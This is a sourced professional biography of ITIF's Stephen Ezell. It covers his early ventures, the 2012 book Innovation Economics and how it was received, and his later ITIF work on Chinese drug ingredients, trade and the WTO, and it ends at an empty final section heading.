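# Stephen Ezell of ITIF: a professional biography

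## Education, early ventures and the institute he joined

Stephen Ezell works on innovation policy, meaning what governments do to help companies develop and adopt new products, processes and business models faster. He is executive vice president for global innovation policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, DC. Before moving into policy, he worked at a small investment bank, an internet start-up, the NASDAQ stock market and a consulting firm. The main account of those years is his profile on ITIF's website, *Stephen Ezell*. Hosts of his talks have published shorter versions, often in nearly the same words, so they do little to confirm it. The companies' own records are a better check, and they do not support the profile on one point, his part in founding the start-up.

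### Georgetown and the first ventures

Ezell earned a Bachelor of Science from Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service and an honors certificate from its Landegger Program in International Business Diplomacy. ITIF gives no year for either. Sources differ on his major. The author biography in *Seizing the White Space* (2007), a report he helped write for the Finnish government agency Tekes, lists international economics. The Org's *Stephen Ezell*, a compiled career profile that deserves less weight, lists international business.

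The certificate is a course that a small number of honors students take alongside their degree. Georgetown University's *Honors Certificate* lists its current subjects as finance, accounting, data science, business-government relations, global strategy, business ethics, project finance and political risk (the chance that a new law or government will harm an investment). Some of these were surely added after Ezell's student days, but the core subject, how companies and governments deal with each other across borders, is close to what he later wrote about.

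His first venture seems to have been Lynx Capital, a boutique investment bank. These small firms typically advise companies on raising money or on buying and selling businesses, and lack the lending and trading arms of a large bank. ITIF calls him a cofounder of Lynx, but The Org lists him as an analyst there and at each of his next three employers. Those include Peer Insight, which he certainly helped found, so The Org's job titles are imprecise. Nothing from Lynx itself confirms whether he cofounded it, and the firm's dates are unknown.

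Brivo Systems is better documented. It began in 1999 as Mental Physics, Inc., according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Brivo Systems celebrates its 15-year anniversary*, and aimed to solve a problem with early online shopping, that parcels arrived when nobody was home. Its product was the Smart Box, an internet-connected locker with a web application that controlled which shops and carriers could use it and for which deliveries. When the dot-com crash of 2001 reduced demand for such devices, Brivo applied the same technology to office doors. A company could use a web page to control who could enter each of its buildings and to see who had entered. By June 2001, Brivo was selling one version of the service for a few doors at a single site and another for several sites (Brivo Systems, 2001).

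Customers bought the door hardware and paid a monthly subscription for software that ran on Brivo's servers. This arrangement, now common, was new enough in building security that the industry argued through 2001 and 2002 over whether security data should travel over the internet at all, according to the Tekes report.

ITIF lists Ezell as a cofounder of Brivo. Other accounts name other founders, chiefly Carter Griffin, Tim Ogilvie and Mark Stein. *Carter Griffin*, a page from Updata, the investment firm where Griffin is now a partner, lists him as cofounder, and as chairman and chief executive until Brivo was sold. An anniversary statement from Brivo (2020) calls Steve Van Till, who later ran the company for many years, its founder, and the Tekes report, which Ezell helped write, calls him a cofounder. People around Brivo have evidently used "founder" loosely, since Brivo Systems (2005) said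 when it promoted Van Till that he had "joined" in 1999 as chief technology officer.

Ezell was at NASDAQ by 2002, so he worked at Brivo within roughly its first three years. His biographies differ on whether he cofounded the company. PIDS's *Stephen Ezell*, a speaker profile from the Philippine Institute for Development Studies for a 2018 conference, says only that he worked at the start-up. USCC's *Stephen Ezell*, a biography from April 2022 for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists Peer Insight as the only company he cofounded. The claim that he cofounded Brivo comes from ITIF's profile and copies of it, so "early employee" is the safer description.

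### NASDAQ

Ezell worked in NASDAQ's New Service Development group on services beyond trading for companies that list their shares. Offering such services is one way exchanges compete for listings.

Nasdaq launched the Market Intelligence Desk, the first of the group's two known products, on 19 June 2002, initially for about 100 of its nearly 4,000 listed companies (Nasdaq, 2002). A chief executive who saw the company's shares jump could call a dedicated number and ask a specialist why. The specialist used more than 100 data sources, including Nasdaq's own trading systems, and also alerted companies to news coverage, changes in analysts' ratings and talk in internet chat rooms. Nasdaq promoted the desk as having no commission to earn. It also planned to use the calls to learn what other services companies might want.

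The second product, the NASDAQ Corporate Services Network, was a web portal for public companies. Nasdaq said listed companies could use it to send out press releases, broadcast meetings to investors, insure their directors and train their staff in the rules. One tool dealt with a requirement, effective 30 June 2003, that company insiders report changes in their shareholdings electronically within 48 hours.

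ITIF writes that Ezell "spearheaded" the creation of both services. When David Weild, the vice chairman who led NASDAQ's Corporate Client Group, left the company, NASDAQ credited him with launching them. Both claims can be true, since companies usually credit the executive in charge and Ezell may well have led the work under him. NASDAQ's launch announcement for the desk does not mention Ezell. The claim about Ezell goes back to his years at Peer Insight, when his author biography in the 2007 Tekes report said he spearheaded both services. The only evidence for the size of his contribution is therefore biographies from the two employers he had after NASDAQ.

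### Peer Insight and service innovation

Ezell cofounded Peer Insight, a research and consulting firm that studied how service companies innovate. Tim Ogilvie, one of the founders of Brivo, was its chief executive. ITIF dates the firm's founding to 2003, but The Org's *Tim Ogilvie* and the company profile at IoT For All, a technology website, both date it to 2004. The firm's own report for Tekes lists Ezell as a cofounder and vice president of client services.

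Service innovation means creating new services, or new ways of delivering and charging for them. An example from that report is General Electric's aviation division, which used to sell jet engines to airlines and began to sell them "thrust" instead. The airline pays for a promise that its aircraft will be able to take off on schedule, and General Electric is responsible if it can't. The airline gets an expensive, ageing asset off its books, and its mechanics get a partner with its own reasons to keep the engine running. The engine doesn't have to change. The innovation is in how the seller and buyer divide work and risk, so a search of laboratories and patents would miss it.

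At Peer Insight, Ezell led the Global Service Innovation Consortium, a research programme on how large companies develop new services. Between January 2004 and January 2007, its researchers interviewed more than 600 people who had developed new services and analysed 100 projects at about forty corporations. Participants included Apple, McDonald's, the Mayo Clinic and NASDAQ, Ezell's former employer. The researchers classified each project using a scheme by Larry Keeley of the consultancy Doblin, which divides innovation into ten types, including those concerning the product, the brand, the sales channel, the network of partners and the way the company makes money.

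Doblin had earlier applied the scheme to manufactured goods and found that nearly 80 percent of the effort went into two of the ten types, the product's performance and the system of products around it. Peer Insight found that effort in services was spread far more evenly, with the largest share going to the customer's overall experience with the company. It then compared the 25 most successful projects with the 20 least successful. The successful projects stood out most for their attention to customer experience and their use of outside partners. Nineteen of the 25 showed solid or strong signs that the company had deliberately designed the customer's experience.

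The Tekes report calls this a correlation and notes that seven projects with the strongest signs of such design were not among the top 25. The programme recruited companies that ranked first or second in their markets and relied on the accounts of people who had run the projects. Peer Insight's analysts did the scoring while the firm sold advice on designing customer experience. For these reasons, the findings are better read as informed observation of what leading companies were doing than as a test of what works.

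What turned this into a policy subject was the weight of services in the economy. By the report's figures they made up 82 percent of American output in mid-2006, and about two-thirds of Finland's economy in 2005. Tekes, which distributed Finland's public money for research and development, had begun a five-year programme called Serve to help Finnish companies create new services, and it asked Peer Insight what American firms could teach them. Ezell, Ogilvie and three colleagues profiled twelve companies in finance, professional services, trade and logistics, on the basis of 64 interviews. (One of the twelve was Brivo. The author biographies at the back of the report do not name it.)

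They concluded, encouragingly for a small country, that size matters less in services than in manufacturing, because the internet has made information cheap to distribute and small firms are closer to their customers. They also observed that universities had neglected the subject and that European governments, through agencies like Tekes, were doing more than the United States to promote it. According to OurEnergyPolicy's *Stephen Ezell*, Peer Insight also helped other governments introduce national strategies for service innovation. Consulting on how companies could design better services thus led to the policy question of whether public support for innovation should extend beyond the laboratory.

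Ezell returned to the subject at ITIF with *Innovating in a Service-Driven Economy* (2015). The Wilson Center's *Stephen Ezell* lists Richard Cuthbertson and Peder Inge Furseth as his coauthors. The book broadly argues that services now drive the economy, so organisations need a deliberate method for innovating in them. Peer Insight had put the same premise to the Finns eight years earlier.

### ITIF

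A think tank studies public questions and tries to persuade policymakers to adopt its conclusions. It usually has no students or consulting clients, and it relies on grants and donations. Robert Atkinson, who had been a vice president at another Washington think tank, the Progressive Policy Institute, founded ITIF in 2006. According to ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*, he was its president for the next 20 years and is now a senior fellow. ITIF's first co-chairs were two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat.

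ITIF says its mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity. Its staff write reports, testify to legislatures, hold events and advise officials. It says that innovation is "almost always a force for good", that economic policy should put growth before redistribution, and that companies, including large ones, usually innovate most when they compete under relatively few restrictions. Unlike orthodox free-market advocates, it wants the state to fund research and skills and to support the industries of the future. It also wants governments to resist what it calls innovation mercantilism, in which countries win technology industries by unfair means, such as forcing foreign firms to hand over their technology.

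Many of its donors stand to gain from such policies. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists 61 that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, without the amounts. Five are foundations, one is anonymous, and the other 55 are companies and trade associations. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft; the chip makers Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Samsung and TSMC; the drug makers Eli Lilly, Merck, Novartis and Pfizer; and the trade associations of the American chip and drug industries. Semiconductors and pharmaceuticals later became two of Ezell's main subjects.

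In February 2017, a headline on the technology site Gizmodo mocked ITIF as a group that takes the tech industry's money and then complains that coverage of the industry is too negative. Michael Knetter, a former dean of the Wisconsin School of Business, raised the funding issue more mildly. He agreed with the productivity figures in an ITIF study of information technology but advised some caution because technology companies were among the institute's contributors.

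ITIF defends its independence by citing an internal code of ethics that includes editorial independence as a principle. It can also cite its support for two anti-piracy bills in Congress, the PROTECT IP Act and the Stop Online Piracy Act, which it acknowledged many of its supporters opposed. But film and music companies, which wanted those bills, are among its donors today, which weakens the example. The donor list cannot show that money changed any conclusion, since companies may simply fund an institute that already agrees with them. Still, a reader should know who funds ITIF when one of its analysts recommends a subsidy or tax credit for an industry on the list.

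ITIF does not give the year Ezell joined. He was still at Peer Insight in April 2007, when Tekes published the report listing him as the contact. By 2011, a year before their book *Innovation Economics*, he was writing with Atkinson for ITIF on American manufacturing. He probably joined as a senior analyst. That title still appears at the top of his author page at The Globalist, an online magazine, although the biography below it lists him as a vice president.

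## Innovation Economics, the 2012 book with Robert Atkinson

In 2012, while he was a senior analyst at ITIF, Ezell published *Innovation Economics: The Race for Global Advantage* with Robert Atkinson, then the institute's president. Yale University Press released the book on 4 September. Ezell and Atkinson argue that countries compete for the industries that innovation creates, and that the United States is losing because its government has no explicit policy for winning.

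In Fraser's *Author Interview* (2014), for the news service Intellectual Property Watch, Atkinson said the idea came partly from foreign delegations who visited ITIF to ask how America had done it. The visitors described everything their governments were doing to promote innovation, and ITIF had to tell them that the US government was doing rather little.

### The argument

Innovation economics is a school of thought older than the book. It is also called neo-Schumpeterian economics, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as a process in which new products and firms displace old ones. Conventional economists, in Atkinson and Ezell's account, care most about whether prices reflect costs, because accurate prices send labour and capital to where they are worth most. Innovation economists think that most growth comes from innovation and rising productivity, the amount workers produce for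 a given effort. Innovation and productivity growth depend not only on prices but also on whether entrepreneurs take risks, universities pass knowledge to companies, and governments pay for research and training.

Atkinson and Ezell then turn to competition between countries. Governments want industries that pay high wages and rely on specialised knowledge, and by 2012 about three dozen had national strategies for getting them, but the United States did not. In the mid-1960s the US government spent more on research and development (R&D) than the rest of the world combined, according to ITIF's *At "Innovation Economics" Launch, Sobering Data and Noble Aspirations* (2012). By 2012 the country ranked 22nd in government funding of university research, and its tax credit for corporate R&D, once the world's most generous, ranked 27th. Ezell told the launch audience that treating the economy with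 occasional remedies was like expecting a weakened heart to recover with an injection or a pill.

The book's evidence of damage comes largely from manufacturing. Many economists attributed the loss of factory jobs to automation, as with farm jobs a century earlier. Ezell and Atkinson dispute this in a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in his 2012 review on Marginal Revolution. In the 1990s manufacturing productivity rose 56 percent and employment fell 1 percent. In the 2000s productivity rose 61 percent, but employment fell 32 percent. These figures imply that output grew by roughly half in the first decade and by about a tenth in the second. This is good evidence against automation as the main cause, but it does not establish that foreign competition was the cause, since two recessions had also reduced demand.

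Even that tenth depended on one sector, computers and electronics, which accounted for 113 percent of manufacturing growth in the 2000s, so the other sectors together shrank. Cowen cautioned that much of the computer growth was improvement in quality. Statisticians count a faster machine as more output, even if the factory ships no more machines and employs fewer people.

Semiconductors belong to the computer and electronics sector, which the book treats as a whole, and they have no chapter of their own. Their importance in Ezell's later work doesn't show that they were a focus for him in 2012.

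Atkinson and Ezell reviewed books and articles on Britain's industrial decline and concluded that America was repeating Britain's mistakes, including weak support for innovation, conflict between managers and workers, short-term investment and the defence of a strong currency. According to Porchlight Books' *Innovation Economics*, a bookseller's review, they identify twenty major causes of the decline. Ezell presented the comparison in London in January 2013. The announcement of his talk, LSE Network Economy Forum's *LSE Tech policy workshop with the author of Innovation Economics* (2013), calls the similarities between the two declines "truly striking".

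### A lost industry and standard trade theory

Atkinson and Ezell argue that economists missed a decline on this scale because most of them think the mix of industries in an economy is unimportant. American Compass, a conservative think tank, attributes the classic statement of that view to Michael Boskin, an adviser to the first President Bush: a hundred dollars of potato chips is worth the same as a hundred dollars of computer chips.

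The view rests on the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that each country gains by specialising in what it produces relatively cheaply and importing the rest. In *Why the Global Economy Fails to Maximize Innovation and How to Fix It*, Atkinson (2013) associated this theory with a time when rich countries mostly sold industrial goods and poor ones raw materials. Governments can now try to create an advantage in an advanced industry, and can take one away from another country.

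An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 10,000 people in a country build wind turbines, and each adds $150,000 a year to national output. A foreign government subsidises its own manufacturers until the domestic industry closes. The workers find other jobs, where each adds $100,000, so the country loses $500 million a year. But its power companies pay $600 million less for turbines. On the standard account, the country is $100 million better off, and foreign taxpayers have paid for the gain.

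Atkinson and Ezell would say that the calculation leaves out later losses. If 2,000 of the workers stay unemployed, the country loses another $200 million and is worse off. It may also lose the suppliers, the engineers' experience and the research that would have produced the next turbine. Rebuilding them could cost far more than keeping them would have. Standard theory allows for such losses, so the disagreement is about how common and how large they are, and whether a government can recognise them in time.

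In *Fighting Innovation Mercantilism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in winter 2011, Ezell argued that the productivity of a country's sectors matters more than its mix of sectors, and that productivity in most large economies rises chiefly because ordinary firms improve. He attributed about 80 percent of the benefit of information technology to its use and only 20 percent to its production. This is compatible with the book's concern about losing industries, since a country may gain most from better shops and hospitals and still suffer when it loses its turbine makers. But the article makes the loss of any one industry look less decisive than the book's language of a race suggests.

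### Fair competition and innovation mercantilism

The same article gives the fullest definition of innovation mercantilism, which the book's seventh chapter calls cheating. A country practices it by manipulating currencies, markets, technical standards, intellectual property rights and similar instruments to give its technology exports an unfair advantage. The purpose is to move jobs and innovative activity from one country to another, whereas good innovation policy increases the total amount of both.

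ITIF's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Innovation Policy* (2010) sorted policies into four classes by who benefits, and Ezell's article later used the same classes.

| Class | Effect on the country | Effect on the rest of the world | Ezell's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Gains | Gains | A tax credit for R&D |
| Ugly | Gains, at least for a time | Loses | Forced transfer of technology |
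| Bad | Does not gain | Does not gain | India's tariffs on computer equipment |
| Self-destructive | Loses | Gains | Brazil's treatment of drug patents |

India is the clearest case. It taxed imported computers to build up its own manufacturers, and research that Ezell cites found an economic loss of $1.30 for every dollar of tariff, because banks, shops and transport firms had to pay more for their equipment. Brazil fits the "self-destructive" category poorly. Ezell says that its copying of patented drugs drove investment to countries such as Mexico, but he also says that the whole world suffers because companies do less drug research, and this second claim would make the policy "bad" instead.

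An R&D tax credit easily qualifies as fair competition because it lowers the cost of research, other countries benefit from some of the resulting knowledge, and they can offer credits of their own. Ezell therefore described France's credit, which was six times as generous as the American one, as tough but fair competition. He said the same of the Netherlands and Switzerland, which taxed profits from newly patented products at just 5 percent.

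Forced technology transfer fails. Under this policy, a government lets a foreign company enter its market only if the company hands its know-how to a local partner, which then becomes its competitor. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid this condition. Ezell wrote that China continued to impose it after joining the WTO, through informal agreements made when companies applied for joint ventures.

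Atkinson told Fraser that China had a reasonable idea when it proposed to use government purchasing to encourage innovation, as other countries had done. But the conditions made the policy mercantilist, because a foreign company could get into the catalogue of approved products only by manufacturing in China and giving its intellectual property to Chinese companies.

A factory subsidy is harder to classify. Atkinson and Ezell want a tax credit that would cover ordinary capital investment, so they cannot object to all public support for factories. WTO rules forbid subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic parts, and a subsidy with either condition would be mercantilist by Ezell's standard. But a grant open to companies from any country could persuade a manufacturer to build in Ohio instead of South Korea. It may break no rule, yet it moves production from one country to another,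 which is what Ezell says mercantilists do. The definition does not settle such cases, which became pressing for him once the US government began to subsidise chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

### What the authors recommended

The authors organise their programme under eight words beginning with "I", which Blog Business World's *Innovation Economics* (2012) lists as inspiration, intention, insight, incentives, investment, institutional innovation, information technology and an international framework. The first three amount to setting ambitious goals, making competitiveness a national priority and measuring performance better. The rest contain the substance, and the best outline of it is in Issues in Science and Technology's *Prescription for Productivity*, a review by Carol Corrado, an economist at the Conference Board and Georgetown University. The main proposals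 were these:

- a tax credit for companies' spending on R&D, worker training and capital equipment;
- about $30 billion a year more in public spending on R&D;
- a National Innovation Foundation to help businesses adopt new technology and reorganise their work;
- technology roadmaps, and coordination across government departments to promote strategic industries;
- a new international economic framework, comparable to the Bretton Woods agreements of 1944, under which the World Bank would stop encouraging countries to grow through exports.

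Atkinson also called for stricter enforcement of trade agreements and better technical education. He cited Germany's Fraunhofer system, a network of more than 60 institutes where companies and universities work together on early-stage research, before the companies compete over products.

Most of this would help any company that invests, whatever its industry. That partly answers the common objection that governments are poor at choosing industries, because a general tax credit leaves the choice to companies. But officials would still have to select the strategic industries, and the Indian tariffs show how such a choice can go wrong.

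### Reception

The Economist reviewed *Innovation Economics* in October 2012. In an excerpt the publisher uses to promote the book, the magazine called it valuable and agreed that American leadership in several areas had eroded faster than most Americans thought. It also accepted that innovation depends on fragile networks of companies and institutions, and that innovation mercantilism can seriously damage its targets even when the country practising it gains nothing in the long run. Publishers choose favourable excerpts, but this one endorses much of the book's argument. In The New York Times, Steve Lohr wrote that Atkinson and Ezell made a forceful case for giving science and technology special treatment in the budget.

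Economists were more divided. Cowen found the book informative and worth engaging with, but "far more mercantilist than I feel comfortable with". Atkinson and Ezell had themselves spent a chapter condemning mercantilism in others.

In The Huffington Post, Dean Baker (2012), an economist who had warned of the housing bubble, rejected their account of the slump. He argued that the bubble had been generating $1.4 trillion of demand a year and that nothing replaced this demand when the bubble burst. In his view, a shortage of innovation explained little of the slump, and the economy needed a larger stimulus. He welcomed several of the proposals but complained that Atkinson and Ezell never asked whether patents were the right way to reward research. He put the extra cost of patented drugs at $270 billion a year and pointed to prizes and direct public funding as alternatives.

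Corrado thought Atkinson and Ezell had exaggerated the decline. She argued that trade deficits come mainly from Americans saving too little, and that foreign companies had continued to invest in the United States until the financial crisis. American workers in 2010 were still 25 percent more productive than Europeans and 30 percent more productive than the Japanese. Other countries were catching up, so the decline was only relative.

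At least one of Atkinson's statistics supports her suspicion. He told Fraser that America had fewer new engineering graduates than 25 years earlier. A reader, Gabriel J. Michael, commented under the interview that a comparison with 20 or 30 years earlier would have shown an increase, and linked to federal data.

Corrado also found that the book largely dismissed service industries and left out what companies learn from their customers. This gap is odd, given Ezell's research at Peer Insight.

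The deepest objection to the book's argument came from a 1994 essay in Foreign Affairs, in which the economist Paul Krugman wrote that "countries are not to any important degree in competition with each other". Two soft-drink companies are rivals because one's sale is usually the other's loss, but two countries are also each other's customers and suppliers. When one becomes more productive, the other can buy better goods for less and sell to a richer market. A country's living standards depend mostly on its own productivity.

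ITIF (2011) replied that a country that refuses to believe it is in a race is sure to lose it, and noted that the United States had ranked last of 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation competitiveness over the previous decade. That reply is weak because it assumes the race that Krugman denies, and because a leader has less room to improve than a country starting far behind. In *Does the U.S. Economy Compete with Other Economies?* (2012), written to accompany the book, ITIF conceded that economists were right that companies compete, but said they were wrong to limit competition to companies.

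The turbine example is the better answer. If a foreign government can take away a country's industry, and the knowledge and suppliers that go with it are slow to return, then the policy lowers that country's future productivity, which is a loss by Krugman's own standard. This supports the claim that countries compete in particular industries under particular conditions, but it doesn't show that national economies as a whole compete.

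### The aim of regaining the lead by 2020

Atkinson and Ezell offered their programme as a road map for regaining America's innovation advantage by 2020. ITIF's description of the book does not say how to measure that advantage, so whether the goal was met depends on the measure used.

The trade record is discouraging. In *The Race to the Top* (2020), David Sainsbury, a former British science minister, wrote that the American trade balance in advanced technology goods had been declining for decades and had turned negative in 2002. He still treated this as part of a loss of competitive advantage. Atkinson and Ezell put great weight on trade, so the aim failed by a standard close to their own. But Corrado's point about savings applies here too, since a country can innovate well and still import more than it exports.

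The United States did better in broader rankings. The Global Innovation Index, which combines dozens of measures of research, education, business conditions and output, ranked it tenth in 2012 and third in 2020, behind Switzerland and Sweden. The index's methods changed over those years, so the size of the rise means little.

In June 2014 Atkinson told Fraser that he did not think the prospects were strong for an adequate American response over the next five years. Al Hodge, an economic development consultant who reviewed the book for Global Atlanta in about 2022, judged that Presidents Obama and Trump had enacted some of its recommendations and ignored or modified others.

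There is no evidence that the book caused the measures policymakers did enact. Congress made the R&D tax credit permanent in 2015, but the credit dated from 1981 and had many other supporters. A national network of manufacturing institutes on the Fraunhofer model also went ahead, but the Obama administration had proposed it before the book appeared.

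## His role and main subjects at ITIF

Ezell rose from senior analyst to executive vice president at ITIF, and by 2026 his work there ranged from drug ingredients and customs duties to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it is about China. His complaints about China's trade practices have changed little since 2011, but the responses he proposes have become more drastic.

### Titles and duties

Ezell was a senior analyst in 2012 and, according to PIDS, vice president for global innovation policy by 2018. He kept that title for more than seven years, and it appears in the witness list for a House hearing on 17 March 2026, reproduced in Hill Heat's *The World Trade Organization's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). By early April, ITIF's website listed him as executive vice president.

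ITIF does not appear to have announced the promotion, even when Daniel Castro succeeded Atkinson as president on 4 May 2026. ITIF (2026) named "Vice President Stephen Ezell" among the senior staff who would support Castro. The old title also appears in the witness list for a July hearing, the Senate Aging Committee's *Behind the Label* (2026), and in the author note of an ITIF paper later that month. Old biographies often stay in circulation, so the change still most likely happened in late March or early April. The promotion may not have brought new duties, since profiles with the old title already mention his two other posts, as director of ITIF's Center for Life Sciences Innovation and leader of the Global Trade and Innovation Policy Alliance (GTIPA).

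ITIF describes Ezell as a member of its senior executive team who leads its global work on science and technology policy, competitiveness, trade and manufacturing. Much of this work is writing for officials. Four of the twelve publications on his ITIF page in late November 2026 are comments to US agencies, which usually invite them from the public when planning a rule or opening an investigation. One July comment to the Office of Management and Budget argued that the agency's proposed rule on federal grants had a commendable aim but would do severe and lasting damage to American science.

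He also testifies to Congress, including to the health subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to POPVOX, a website that tracks hearings. Over about two months in autumn 2025, the public events listed on his page included a forum on Argentina's life sciences industry, a seminar course for congressional staff and a talk in Copenhagen on how Europe could get more from its advanced technology companies.

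The twelve publications date from 29 June to 15 October 2026. Half concern the life sciences:

| Subject | Number | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 6 | China's drug and biotechnology industry (4), German drug prices, measuring the impact of research |
| Regional competitiveness | 2 | Indexes of regions in Europe, North America and India |
| Trade | 1 | Agreements among American allies |
| Semiconductors | 1 | The shortage of memory chips |
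| AI | 1 | National policies around the world |
| Research funding | 1 | Rules for federal grants |

The comments on measuring research went to the National Institutes of Health, so they could be counted under research funding instead, which would leave five items in the life sciences. The list covers less than four months, which is too short to judge the balance of subjects across his career.

### Joint work through GTIPA

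GTIPA is a network of more than 60 think tanks. Its members believe that globalization can bring lasting prosperity if countries follow the rules and base their growth on innovation throughout the economy. The network publishes joint studies, which ITIF lists on Ezell's page although many people wrote them.

Eleven member think tanks produced the *Transatlantic Subnational Innovation Competitiveness Index 3.0* (September 2026), which compares 213 regions in 13 countries on 14 measures of innovation to show where each is strong or weak. National averages hide regional differences, and regional governments control many of the relevant policies. A companion index from October, which ITIF produced with the Institute for Competitiveness in India, compares 87 Indian and American regions on 12 measures of their knowledge economy, globalization and capacity for innovation. Both indexes use commonly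 available statistics, which allow comparison across borders but leave out anything that only some countries measure.

GTIPA's collection on AI policy came out on the same day as the transatlantic index. It contains 32 short contributions from 28 think tanks, covering 30 countries. In the introduction, ITIF calls AI the general-purpose technology of the decade, meaning one that changes most industries, as electricity did, and says that much about its capacity and direction is still uncertain. The collection surveys members' opinions, so although Ezell leads GTIPA, the individual contributions are not evidence of his own views on AI.

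### Drugs and biotechnology

In *Testimony to the Special Committee on Aging Regarding Foreign Ownership and Control*, Ezell (2026) told senators on 15 July that the United States had become dependent on China for drug ingredients and might one day depend on it for new medicines as well.

The active ingredient is the part of a medicine that treats the patient, and manufacturers make it from simpler chemicals known as key starting materials. Ezell traced the industry's move to Asia through the files that ingredient makers submit to the US Food and Drug Administration. In 1981, Europe had 63 percent of the active files and the United States had 25 percent. By 2024, Europe had 6 percent and the United States 3 percent, while China had 45 percent and India 43 percent. These figures count files rather than tonnes produced, but a change this large still suggests that production moved.

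This is in large part because making an active ingredient costs 35 to 40 percent less in China, and 30 to 35 percent less in India, than in the United States. Ezell attributes part of China's advantage to subsidies, cheap land and state loans. He says some Chinese producers have recently cut prices of important starting materials by 40 to 50 percent, which can drive competitors out of the market.

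Indian manufacturers buy many of their materials from China, so India is a less independent alternative than it looks. Nearly 41 percent of the starting materials for ingredients approved in the United States come only from China. Ezell cites a Brookings Institution estimate that at least a quarter of the drugs sold in the United States, by volume, involve Chinese active ingredients. Estimates that include India's purchases from China go as high as 47 percent.

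China is also catching up in research. In 2016 it hosted 5 percent of the world's clinical trials of innovative drugs, while the United States hosted 45 percent. China now hosts 30 percent and the United States 33 percent. Foreign companies bought the rights to Chinese drugs in 5 deals in 2015 and 157 in 2025. Ezell acknowledges that China achieved much of this legitimately, through investment in research, infrastructure and training.

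He is less convincing on the hearing's subject, hidden ownership. His clearest example, an Alabama aircraft engine maker with patriotic branding and a Chinese state-owned parent, has nothing to do with drugs. His three biotechnology cases are the gene-sequencing company BGI, the gene-synthesis company GenScript and WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for other drug companies. BGI fits best, since it sells in America through a California company it bought in 2012. Ezell doubts that WuXi is a case of false branding and instead accuses it of concealing its ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military. WuXi denies military affiliation and has sued over its inclusion on a Pentagon list. None of the three cases shows who controls the supply of common drug ingredients, such as those in antibiotics and painkillers, where the dependence he describes is greatest.

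In August, a longer ITIF paper on active ingredients recommended tax incentives, limits on imports, regulatory reform and government stockpiles to support production at home and in allied countries. A filing that month about German drug prices urged the US government to press other rich countries to pay more for innovative medicines, rather than adopt their low prices itself. The drug makers among ITIF's donors would gain directly from that policy.

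### China's industrial practices

Ezell made a broader case against China in April 2022, in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In *U.S.-China Innovation, Technology, and Intellectual Property Concern*, Ezell (2022) said that China had broken the bargain it made when it joined the WTO in 2001. It had promised that the state would not direct companies' commercial decisions. Instead, he said, China sought to lead in virtually every advanced industry and used innovation mercantilism to do so.

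Ezell argued that subsidies reduce innovation everywhere when they let a company sell below cost and take customers from a more inventive rival. The rival then has less revenue to spend on research, so the next generation of products comes later or not at all.

Ezell supported this with academic studies. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that growing competition from Chinese imports could explain about 40 percent of the slowdown in American patenting between the 1990s and the period from 1999 to 2007. Studies of Canada also found harm. But in Europe, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that Chinese competition accounted for almost 15 percent of the increase in patenting, computer use and productivity. Ezell reported this result but preferred a later paper by Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau, who found that the effect on patents disappeared after they allowed for existing trends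 in each industry.

Even the studies that support his view do not quite prove it, because they measure the effect of Chinese imports regardless of what made them cheap. A Chinese factory that won customers through low wages and good management would reduce its rivals' revenue just as a subsidised one would. To blame mercantilism, one has to know how much of China's success came from unfair practices.

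ITIF tried to estimate this for particular industries, but its results depend heavily on assumptions. For telecommunications equipment, it assumed that the European companies Ericsson and Nokia took over all the sales of China's Huawei and ZTE, and calculated that the industry's research spending would rise by 20 percent. This doesn't account for customers who bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap and would otherwise have bought less.

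Solar panels are a harder case for Ezell, as he partly admits. He says Chinese manufacturers received $42 billion in subsidies from 2010 to 2012 and put 200 to 300 American start-ups out of business. But Chinese panel prices fell by 85 percent between 2009 and 2017, and he credits the Chinese companies with real improvements in manufacturing. He argues that the failed companies might have developed better technologies, but nobody can measure that loss.

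His testimony criticizes China, but a table in it classes the country's support for technical education and faster broadband as helpful to global innovation, and its research subsidies as neutral.

His remedies were already severe. He wanted Congress to revoke China's permanent normal trade relations, which give its goods the same tariffs as those of most other countries, and to review its trade status every year, as it had before 2002. He also wanted the US government to bring more WTO cases against China without waiting for companies to complain, because by his count China had lost all 21 that the WTO had decided. But winning a case might achieve little, because the WTO's appeals body had stopped working in 2019 and the losing country could leave the ruling unresolved by appealing.

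His most ambitious idea was a "NATO for trade", whose members could retaliate together if China threatened one member's economy. For example, if China threatened to expel one country's students, all the members could agree to ban Chinese students.

### Trade and the WTO

Despite this record of disappointment, Ezell defended the WTO before a House subcommittee on 17 March 2026. He presented ITIF's written statement, *Advancing America's Interests at the World Trade Organization's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). In it, ITIF called the WTO a vital part of a rules-based trading system and the only global forum where the United States could influence the rules for its technology industries. The WTO's 166 members account for 98 percent of world trade.

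ITIF's first priority was an agreement, in force since 1998, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads. Members had to renew it every two years or so, and ITIF wanted to make it permanent. The United States has a large stake in the agreement because it ran a surplus of $266.8 billion in digitally deliverable services in 2023. The direct threat to exports looks modest, since the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that applying existing tariffs to digital services would cut rich countries' exports by about 0.5 percent. Another OECD finding gave ITIF a better argument, which is that such duties mostly burden consumers in the country that charges them.

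ITIF also wanted the United States to rejoin talks on electronic commerce that the Biden administration had left in 2023, and to support the Information Technology Agreement, under which more than 80 countries abolished tariffs on hundreds of products. ITIF conceded that President Trump's tariffs had put the United States out of full compliance with the agreement.

The statement was much less conciliatory on China. WTO members must normally give every other member the best tariff they give anyone, and ITIF considered this rule inadequate for an economy like China's. ITIF said that China should not belong to the WTO if it would not follow the rules, or at least should not enjoy the same benefits as countries that follow them. Ezell had told the commission this in almost the same words four years earlier.

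### From global free trade to a club of allies

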